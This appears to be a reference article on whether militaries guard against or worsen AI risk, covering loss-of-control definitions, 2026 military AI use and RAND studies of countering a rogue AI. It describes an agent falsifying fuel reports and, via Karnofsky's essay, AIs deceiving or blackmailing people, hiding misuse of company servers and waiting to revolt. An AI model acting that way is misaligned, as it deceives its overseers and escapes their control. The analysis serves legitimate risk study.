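# Whether armed forces protect against dangerous AI or add to the danger

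## What the question is and what it depends on

Armed forces control most of the world's organised physical force. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) draw opposite conclusions from this. Some expect soldiers to be a last line of defence, because an army could bomb the data centres an AI system ran on, cut their power or track the system through computer networks if it attacked people. Others expect an AI catastrophe to begin inside the armed forces, because militaries connect AI to weapons, make decisions under time pressure and compete with rivals who do the same.

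Both camps can be right, since armed forces that could stop one kind of AI disaster may cause another. Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different dangers.

### The dangers, one by one

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a supply office tells an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to reduce reported fuel shortages, and the agent edits the reports instead of moving any fuel. That agent is misaligned, but an auditor can fix the problem in an afternoon.

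*Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human control in ways their developers or users did not intend. If the fuel agent locked the auditor out of the accounts and went on placing orders, the supply office would have lost control of it. Writers disagree about how bad things must get before the term applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts advised on, reserves it for cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same wording to keep emergency planning focused on catastrophes.

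Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of "loss of control", found none and proposed a scale. A "deviation", the lowest level, does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for instance human extinction. An army has most to offer in the middle of the scale, where the damage justifies force and force might still work. The phrase also has older military meanings. Stix and colleagues found US defence documents that use it for an adversary taking over a nuclear weapon, for stolen information and for mishaps in air combat, so a general and an AI researcher who agree that loss of control is a serious problem may mean different things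 by it.

How control is lost matters as much as the damage. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between passive and active loss of control. Control is lost passively when people hand important decisions to AI systems because their competitors do so or because they trust the machine's judgement. It is lost actively when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. Armed force is at best an answer to active loss, because it has no target when a government has simply stopped making its own decisions.

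A *rogue AI* is the system responsible for a loss of control, and here usually one that resists being stopped, such as a system that copies itself onto rented servers abroad when its operators try to shut it down. An *AI takeover* goes much further, with AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity against its will. A rogue AI that paralyses a port for a week has not achieved a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

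*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the 1973 Chilean coup as an example of a sudden takeover. The military overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September, six months after his coalition had raised its share of the congressional vote to 44 percent. The paper suggests that a misaligned and sufficiently autonomous AI could one day coordinate something similar remotely, with few signs beforehand.

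In an *AI-enabled coup*, a person or small group uses AI to seize power illegitimately, and humans end up in charge. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their firm's next AI system and use it to gather power. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk or back out, and the AI would replace most of them. Because the AI would be doing what its users asked, work that makes AI systems more obedient can raise the risk of a coup even though it lowers the risk of an AI takeover.

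### What counts as a military institution

"Armed forces" here covers combat forces, the cyber commands that attack and defend computer networks, nuclear forces, and the defence ministries that buy equipment and set policy. They would encounter dangerous AI in different ways. A cyber command might chase a rogue AI across servers, infantry might occupy a data centre, and a ministry decides which AI systems the others use.

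Four features set armed forces apart from a civilian agency with the same budget, and each has drawbacks as well as strengths. A chain of command lets one order move thousands of people, even if the order is mistaken or forged. Secrecy hides plans from an opponent but also keeps outside researchers from seeing the faults in a military AI system. Armed forces have weapons that can destroy a data centre, but any AI system connected to those weapons would have the means to kill. Planning staffs prepare for events that have never happened, which few civilian offices do, but they mostly prepare for war with other states and may be quick to blame another state for an AI accident.

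Armed forces are also made up of people who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says this discretion helps keep a government tied to human interests, and argues that automating the security forces would weaken it.

### How far armed forces use AI in late 2026

The United States publishes the most figures. In December 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform that offers commercial chatbots to roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff. It began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, when it had 1.7 million users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Three weeks later a senior official reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million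 users in one week*). Those totals are a poor measure of danger, because much of the work is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting, and the department clears ChatGPT and Grok on the platform only for unclassified material.

The agents matter more. The Department of War said in June that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of them, up from the 100,000 that DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one agent, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. In May the department signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* reports that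 Agent Network, a project in the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, is meant to use agents from campaign planning through to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is used closer to the fighting. It merges drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps on one screen, where users pick out targets, weigh options and follow results. Maven is a *decision-support system*, meaning software that gives commanders analysis, targets or options while a human formally decides. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The article covers a conference where the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven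 available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) cites officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. These are claims by the system's owners, and they don't include how many targets were wrong or how long a human looked at each.

An *autonomous weapon* goes a step beyond Maven because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The familiar examples are defensive. Kelly (2025), in *National Security & Defense*, mentions Israel's Iron Dome and the US Navy's close-in weapons, which counter missiles that move too fast for humans to decide how to respond, and describes the US forces as cautious about fully autonomous lethal weapons. Autonomy is growing in drones. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study-group paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the war in Ukraine as the most visible case of AI and autonomous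 weapons on a battlefield. It also describes US programmes for coordinating several uncrewed craft at once, and says future munitions may change targets in flight as conditions change.

Much less is public about China. The Belfer Center paper reports that in 2020 China's leadership affirmed "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, as part of modernising the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security organs on request, and researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. This is evidence of intent and research, but it doesn't show how many units use AI or what they use it for. Kelly suspects that China's leaders will rely on AI too heavily, because they complain that many of their untested officers cannot judge situations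 or make operational decisions. He concedes that China's public doctrine suggests otherwise.

### Having armed forces and giving them more AI

One question is whether having armed forces makes the world safer from dangerous AI. No government is about to abolish its army over this, so the answer matters mainly for how careful everyone else needs to be. If soldiers could reliably deal with a rogue AI, companies and regulators would have less to fear from a mistake.

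Whether armed forces should have more AI, or a larger part in governing it, is a separate question from whether they protect against dangerous AI or add to the danger. Governments are already answering it through the contracts they sign. The fact that armies protect us would not by itself show that they should have the best AI, though people often infer this. A bomber, for example, can destroy a data centre without using a language model. Similarly, someone who thinks armies are a net danger might still want them to have good AI for defending networks. A larger part in governance is different again, since a defence ministry could be given the job of inspecting data centres without adding AI to any weapon.

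### A simple accounting

The following formula is this reference's own device for keeping the arguments apart, and it comes from no source:

total risk ≈ p(1 − s) + m

Here p is the chance that a hostile AI arises outside the armed forces and would cause a catastrophe unless they stopped it, and s is the chance that they would stop such an AI by armed response. The last term, m, is the chance that the forces' own AI or their own reaction causes a catastrophe. This includes a war they start over an AI incident and a coup that officers carry out with military AI.

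The numbers in this table are invented. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate how likely loss of control is, and nothing here is an estimate of it.

| Case | p | s | m | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 20% | 3% | 11% |
| No armed forces | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| More AI in the forces | 10% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Arms race | 15% | 20% | 3% | 15% |

With the starting numbers, armed response removes a fifth of a 10% risk, or two percentage points, but the forces add three points of their own, so they increase the total risk slightly. They reduce it whenever p × s is greater than m, which depends heavily on p. People who think AI is more dangerous in general therefore have more reason to want armed forces. For example, someone who puts p at 50% and keeps the other numbers the same gets a total risk of 43% with armed forces and 50% without them.

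In the third row, giving the forces more AI makes them 50% better at stopping a hostile system, but total risk still rises. When p is 10%, raising s by ten points lowers total risk by only one point, which a one-point rise in m cancels out. An AI system that helps soldiers fight a rogue AI is therefore worth having only if it adds very little danger of its own.

The formula is crude. It adds the two terms, which slightly overstates the total because both catastrophes could happen. It also lets each number change without affecting the others, but in practice the AI that a force deploys to raise s may also raise m. The row without armed forces keeps p the same, although a world without armies would probably build AI differently. That row also ignores every other reason to have an army.

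An arms race adds to the danger mainly by raising p. If states rush their AI companies out of fear of each other, and the companies test less, a hostile AI is more likely to appear somewhere, even if every military system works as intended. In the last row, p rises from 10% to 15% and the total rises by four points, which is more than the forces add through m. Armed response would have to succeed about 47% of the time, instead of 20%, to bring the total back to 11%.

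## The argument that armies could defeat a hostile AI

People who see soldiers as a last line of defence assume that an armed response to a hostile AI would probably work, which means a high value for s in the formula above. They seldom spell out why. The argument needs five premises:

1. An AI takeover requires physical force, or control of territory and industry.
2. Human armed forces hold most of that force.
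3. They would recognise the threat in time.
4. They could hit what the AI depends on.
5. They would still be under human command.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would have a 33% chance of being true together (0.8^5). However, the premises would tend to fail together, because an AI clever enough to hide from armies would probably also be clever enough to interfere with their commanders. That raises the combined chance somewhat, but if one premise failed, there would be little else to rely on.

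### The case for the premises

It is hard to see how an AI could keep power over humanity without being able to use force. Suppose an AI emptied bank accounts around the world. Central banks could restore the records from backups while police seized the servers running the AI. To keep the money, the AI would need weapons or armed people on its side to stop the police from entering the building.

States own most of the world's heavy weapons, and AI systems own none. People still fuel, load and repair the weapons that software helps aim. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, describes war up to now as violence that humans design, experience and control, but warns that future weapons may change this.

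A growing AI would also leave traces. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the military theorist Ben Zweibelson (2026) lists large server farms, advanced chips, power supplies and groups of specialised engineers as signs of AI development, and thinks they may be enough for governments to enforce limits on it. Weaker systems would presumably make attempts before stronger ones did, and each failure would put armies on alert.

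The targets would be easy to find, at least at first. A large data centre cannot move, and it needs a constant supply of electricity and cooling. An AI that tried to command an army by forging a general's voice would still need thousands of soldiers to act on the order without checking it.

### Chips, power and spare parts

The best support for the safeguard argument is that AI needs chips and electricity, which people supply and could presumably stop supplying. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, considers what would happen if everyone on Earth suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because human workers run the power plants and the grid has many parts that break and need replacing. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

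Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for its work on national security, is also sceptical about extinction. In May 2025, he described his team's study of nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, an AI would need four things in all three cases: the aim of causing extinction, access to the computer systems that run physical equipment, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* quotes Vermeer's view that the plan would fail if any of these was missing. It also quotes his warning that these capabilities are already in development, even if nobody intends the result.

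However, a takeover is easier than extinction, and the logistics argument is weaker against it. An AI that needs electricians has a reason to keep them alive and working. Dictators also depend on their subjects' labour, and that dependence rarely brings them down. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI that had already taken control could spend decades building machines to replace the people it relied on.

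In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it may never happen. They disagree partly about how good humanoid robots are and about tacit knowledge, the skills workers have but have never written down.

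People also disagree about how little equipment an AI would need to survive. In one thought experiment, everyone has died and a human-level AI has only one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips from homes and data centres, run a new copy of the AI on each, and build more robots from spare parts. Solar panels last for decades, so the AI could survive the collapse of the grid, and it could eventually make chips by simple, slow methods that no company would pay for today. Sceptics reply that the first really powerful AIs will need far more computing power than this, that an unattended grid would fail within days, and that machines built for a working economy soon break down without one. If a few robots can maintain each other with scavenged parts, cutting supply lines will not permanently defeat an AI.

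Cutting off an AI's electricity or chips may also take too long. A data centre stops once its backup power runs out, but shutting down the grid would also cut power to homes and hospitals, and a government would hesitate to do that on a suspicion. A chip embargo would take years to work. If chips fail at an even rate over six years, an AI would still have half of them after three. If it also doubled its efficiency every year (an invented figure), it could then run four times as many copies as before.

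Chip production has weak points that an army could exploit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that governments which rely only on Taiwan for crucial chips risk crippling disruption, and urges states to secure supplies at home. A hostile AI that ran on the same chips would share this weakness. But each country that builds its own factories adds more sites that an army would have to shut down.

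### Karnofsky's reply

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejects the argument that armies could defeat a hostile AI. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and assumes for the sake of argument that AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity. Earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that could invent new weapons and plan better than any government. Karnofsky thinks AIs no cleverer than people could also win, because there would be so many of them.

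His figures come from a report by Cotra that estimates how much computing power human-level AI would take. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation by a computer. He assumes that it takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy of it. The computing power used in training could therefore run the AI for

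10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. Whoever trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training took a year, the same chips could run all 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, it must have used four times as many chips, which could run more than a billion copies at once.

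The result depends heavily on the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would cut the number of copies to about 30 million, still more than ten times the size of the US forces. He notes that using the report's central figures throughout would give more copies than his example does, presumably because training would then take more computing power as well.

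The next steps of the argument are about how three hundred million AI office workers, which would not by themselves be an army, could gain power. The copies could earn money from research, software and financial trading, and spend it on renting hardware to run more copies. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky expects that the population could quickly reach billions, with an economy at least as large as the human one.

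Karnofsky agrees with the safeguard argument that the AIs would start out vulnerable. Most of them would run on servers in a few places, and people who realised what was happening could attack those places or shut them down. The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment.

He suggests several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. They could recruit people by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover. These helpers would rent servers and buy land in their own names, and the authorities would see an ordinary private business. The AIs could also exploit security holes at the company that ran them, so that they appeared to its staff to be hard at work while they used its servers for something else. They might defend a site with drones they already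 operated, or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

Until then the AIs would have good reason to behave. Karnofsky compares them to a population that is ready to revolt but waits for a real chance of winning instead of making isolated, hopeless attacks. Some AIs would get caught causing trouble in the meantime, but he doubts that this would make the world stop using AI. Armies might see little more than minor incidents before a war.

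He thinks limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger. A single escaped system could rent computing power, copy itself and earn money to rent more, and from the outside this might look like people running a trading firm. It would also face little competition from other AIs for servers.

The essay's weakest point is its starting assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Millions of them would have to keep a secret while people used other AIs to look for it, and one intercepted message could expose them. Copies of a single system might manage this better than human conspirators, because each could predict what the others would do. Karnofsky points out that rival AIs offer no protection if they side with each other against humans, but if even a fifth of them stayed loyal to humans, the defenders would have 60 million copies of their own and legal control of most of the hardware.

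### Who would own the hardware

Karnofsky's essay does not estimate the cost of this computing power. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's economic output that year. If prices halved every two and a half to four years, the run would cost between $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036, when his example is set. The largest technology companies could perhaps afford the lower figure. Critics of his scenario expect governments to pay much of the cost, because no major power would want a rival to train such a model first.

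A state that feared spies and sabotage would put its best AI in a fortified site with its own power supply, post soldiers outside, and staff it with people who rarely spoke to outsiders. The AI would then have something close to a headquarters without having to trick anyone, and the state's own soldiers would be protecting it. A foreign army could still bomb the site, but only by starting a war with the state that owned it.

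The same critics think Karnofsky assumes AIs would become powerful too quickly. New drugs typically take ten years or more to reach patients after discovery. A manager who suddenly received a million new workers would struggle to find useful work for them all, and the first developer might have only six months to two years before competitors had similar systems. These are good reasons to doubt that 300 million copies would overwhelm the world in their first year. They matter less to his conclusion, because far fewer AIs in a guarded or well-hidden place could still do most of what he describes.

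### Takeovers that armies cannot fight

Armies destroy things and occupy places, which is of little use against an AI that gains power by persuasion. Stalin won control of the Soviet Union largely by using his post as General Secretary and making and breaking alliances, and his rivals never had an enemy army to fight. An AI that advised enough ministers might gain power in a similar way. Zweibelson imagines a Chinese move against Taiwan in which 80% of Taiwanese people lose the will to resist almost overnight, and most of those who still want to resist rarely use computers or social media. The scenario is fiction, and real propaganda has never worked so fast. But if an AI could do this, Taiwan's army would have no way to stop it.

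People could also become dependent on AI without any trickery. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that superintelligent AIs are likely to end up controlling important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act. They could then use these for their own purposes, or to build power supplies and supply chains beyond human supervision. Suppose an AI ran a country's grid, ports and food deliveries so well that the human operators had retired. The logistics argument would then favour the AI, because the government could still order the army to destroy it, but the country's cities would lose power and then run short of food.

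If an AI prepares in secret, an army has no reason to act until it is too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* suggests that a superintelligence facing only humans could wait, turn people against each other or build a secret base. The essay also says that the outcome depends on what the AI is up against, so defenders with a comparable AI might do much better.

Weapons also cannot stop a disease. In a biological attack, soldiers could enforce quarantines and move supplies, but they would fall ill like everyone else, and the main defence would come from doctors, laboratories and vaccine makers. The Sociable reports RAND's finding that an AI trying to cause extinction this way would still have to reach isolated groups and kill the survivors. An AI trying only to take control could leave the survivors alone, as long as no government was still strong enough to resist it.

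### Military authors on superintelligent opponents

The military authors who have written about this give little support to the argument that armed forces are a safeguard. Patrick Sullivan, a US Army lieutenant colonel in the Army War College's class of 2017, discussed it in War Room, the college's online journal. He thinks armed forces may not see the threat coming, because private companies do most of the research and their interests differ from the state's. He also considers it highly unlikely that the United States could steer research away from superintelligence. He wants national strategy to include hedges against a hostile AI but does not describe any.

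Sullivan even suggests that it is probably best not to try to unplug a superintelligent AI, because a machine that protected itself might treat a single human action as a threat. If he is right, an armed response could start the conflict it was supposed to prevent. His argument that nobody can control the arrival of superintelligence is loose, because it relies on calling that arrival unintended "by definition".

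Zweibelson wrote about it at greater length in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023). He described humans gradually losing their place in military decisions, from approving each important action to watching a machine act and stepping in if necessary. He expected later machines to surpass their supervisors entirely, and believed ordinary humans could not compete with a superintelligent opponent. At the time he thought such an opponent was decades away, but by February 2026 he expected one within ten years.

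In a 2026 article, Zweibelson dismisses the idea that humans could cut off a rogue AI's power as wishful thinking. He predicts a "phantasmal war", in which an AI floods a society with convincing falsehoods and cripples its markets and infrastructure until people can no longer tell what is real. Soldiers would never leave their barracks, and the losing side might not notice that there had been a war. Zweibelson thinks Western officers are badly prepared for this because they learn to seek decisive battles. He recommends the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who taught that all war is deception and that the best generals win without fighting.

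He supports all this with invented scenarios and comparisons to nuclear weapons, and he assumes an AI so capable that hardly any defence could matter. The article is therefore little help in judging how armies would do against a weaker AI. His list of warning signs suggests that armies would have a chance as long as the AI still needed large server farms.

### Early attempts and patient ones

Armed force is most useful against an AI that acts before it is strong enough to win. A few police officers with a warrant could shut down a system that was about as capable as a good hacker and confined to one company's servers. The prospects against a superintelligence are much worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. He is writing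 about competition between the United States and China, but an AI with that advantage could also use it against its owners. The sixth chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "We'd Lose", and its online resources describe trying to counter or contain such systems as "a dicey affair".

The strength of the first hostile AI that armies face depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI systems improved over ten years, armies would probably face several weak attacks and could learn from them. If the same improvement took a few months, their first serious opponent might be one they could not beat.

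A hostile AI might attack too early because it misjudged its own strength, which is hard to measure, or because it expected its developers to replace it soon. Stronger armies give it more reason to wait, which makes s harder to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that armed forces would stop half of all hurried attempts but only one in twenty patient ones. If 60% of hostile AIs hurried, s would be 32%. If fear of the armies then persuaded half of the hurried ones to wait, s would fall to 18.5%, even though the armies were no weaker. The delay would give people more time to find the hidden systems and so reduce p, but AI companies and network security staff would do most of the searching.

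## What an armed response to a rogue AI would involve

How hard it would be to fight a rogue AI depends mostly on where it is running. If it were running in a few known data centres, the police could switch it off, and soldiers would be necessary only if someone was defending the buildings or they were in a hostile country.

An AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world is much harder to attack. Even ordinary AI systems now run across many machines, and Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes there is "no single plug to pull".

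The RAND scientist Michael Vermeer doubts that AI could wipe out humanity, but in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) he studied how the United States could respond to a rogue AI that threatened both its government and human well-being on a large scale. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and looked for responses that the country could carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI programs that would fight the rogue one. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI*, he complains that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

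Vermeer left out bombing power stations and data centres because he thought it would be hard to do globally. He also left out local measures such as cutting power to a single site. An army could do these jobs best, so his paper tests armed force where it is weakest. Bombing a data centre before any rogue AI exists is a different policy, meant to stop one from being built.

### Nuclear explosions in space

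A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere causes a powerful burst of radio waves, called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, without flattening anything on the ground. Its gamma rays knock electrons off molecules in the air below, and these electrons give off radio waves as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. The pulse creates sudden voltages in wires and circuits, much as a radio signal creates a tiny voltage in an aerial. In 1962, the pulse from Starfish Prime, a US test high above the Pacific, put out street lights in Hawaii.

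The pulse has a fast part, which damages electronics, and a slower part, which can wreck long power lines and the equipment attached to them. Vermeer concentrates on the fast part. Its electric field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at its strongest, so an aerial one centimetre long would pick up

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V.

That could permanently damage the small electronic parts connected to it, and longer wires would pick up a higher voltage. However, most computers are indoors. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth, which would leave 50 volts in the same aerial. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Vermeer suspects that the construction of large data centres would shield them especially well. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity.

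A bigger bomb would not help much, because the pulse's electric field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre. Exploding the bomb higher would spread the pulse over a wider area but make it weaker. At heights below 100 km, one explosion affects more than a million km², but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 km², roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of the peak.

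The United States without Alaska and Hawaii covers about 8 million km². Dividing that by 100,000 gives 80 explosions, in the middle of Vermeer's estimate of 50 to 100. He also works out what it would take to hit a tenth of the world's land:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

Covering all the world's land would take 1,500 explosions, nearly as many as the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. They could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which must recover before the next can produce a full pulse. Vermeer does not know how long that would take, and the AI could move between explosions.

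Vermeer names four conditions that would all have to be met. The pulses would have to damage enough equipment, which nobody can test without setting one off. There would have to be enough suitable warheads and missiles. The attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. Other nuclear states would have to hold their fire, although the launches would look to them like a surprise nuclear attack.

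The condition that the attack would hurt the AI more than people is especially doubtful. The pulses might well break the power grid while leaving shielded computers intact. An AI with its own generators, or with backup copies in a bunker, could survive the attack better than the hospitals and telephone networks people depended on. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. He adds that if the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power to those places instead, with much less risk of nuclear war.

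### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers interfering with how the internet routes traffic, disabling the domain name system (which translates website names into numerical addresses), and physically disconnecting the network.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the biggest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would have to take control of nearly all of those carriers. Vermeer expects that most are based abroad, and nobody publishes an official list of them. Automatic monitoring would also detect the withdrawals and might reverse them. A newer security system for these announcements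 relies on a few central keys, which a government could seize or steal, but too few networks use the system for this to work everywhere.

The internet's address book is the domain name system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so this is the easiest kind of shutdown for the US government to attempt. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 duplicates around the world, and many other computers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also save the numerical addresses in advance, in which case the shutdown would cut people off from their banks without stopping the AI.

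Armed forces would be most useful for physically disconnecting the internet. They could cut undersea cables and occupy or blow up exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to each other. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, far too many to disable them all. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. His examples include exchanges in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, so the United States would need its allies' permission or would have to attack them. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic.

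Slow connections would hinder the AI's ability to copy itself much more than its ability to send messages. Suppose, for illustration, that its files take up one terabyte. At one gigabit per second, it could copy itself in a little over two hours. At one megabit per second, the same copy would take about 93 days, but a short message to an existing copy would still arrive in a fraction of a second. Cutting the main cables might therefore stop the AI from spreading but would do little to stop thousands of existing copies from coordinating an attack.

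None of these shutdowns would destroy the AI. Someone would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet. The shutdowns would also disrupt payments, traffic control and military communications.

### Sending AI after AI

The remaining option is to build programs that spread across computer networks as the rogue AI does. One version is "digital vermin," an idea Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These simple programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them.

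Both would have to break into computers, which Vermeer thinks is reasonable to expect if a rogue AI can already do it. Keeping control of them would be harder. A hunter that had to wait for human approval might be too slow to win, but one with as much independence as its target might become a second rogue AI. A kill switch would reduce that risk, unless the rogue AI found the switch and used it. The hunter could have more computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could steal.

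Vermeer considers these programs more promising than pulses or a shutdown, but still highly speculative. In the earlier formula, they would raise both s, the chance of stopping a hostile AI, and m, the danger that the armed forces themselves add. A cyber command that kept a hunter program ready for years would have to make sure that nobody stole it or released it by mistake.

Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, with AI programs attacking first, a shutdown to limit further spread, and nuclear pulses only if everything else failed. But a shutdown could also cut those programs off from the people supervising them. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had spread worldwide. He thinks governments should plan together beforehand, so that many countries could act locally at the same time, and that preventing such a crisis matters most.

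This is a preliminary paper by one researcher, with no experiments. It makes a good case that the United States, acting alone, has no quick way to defeat a rogue AI worldwide. It contains much less about what fifty governments could do if they had agreed in advance which data centres each would switch off.

### Finding out who attacked

A government under attack has to work out who is responsible, a step called attribution, before it can choose a response. Attribution dominated a series of tabletop exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which participants played officials facing an invented crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of the same scenario, "Robot Insurgency".

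Each run took two hours. The players were members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the first turn, they learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the organisers told the players that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and did not communicate with anyone.

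The players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly, in case China was about to move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States would struggle to get that help while sending its navy towards Taiwan.

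A mistake could therefore turn the country whose help was most needed into an enemy. Suppose officials think that wrongly mobilising against China would do four times as much damage as wrongly cooperating with it (again, an invented figure). They should then mobilise only if they are more than 80% sure that China is guilty. Officials with 26 dead and a frightened public might not wait for that much evidence. A clever AI could also plant clues that pointed to China.

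Investigators could prove that an AI came from a Chinese laboratory and still not know the most important thing, which is whether someone in China was directing it or it had escaped. The players wanted better ways to trace an AI's origin and to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. Washington announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.

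Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, so the government could take them while it investigated. The players suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out such shutdowns on a large scale. It would need help from the companies, many of them foreign, that make and run the machines.

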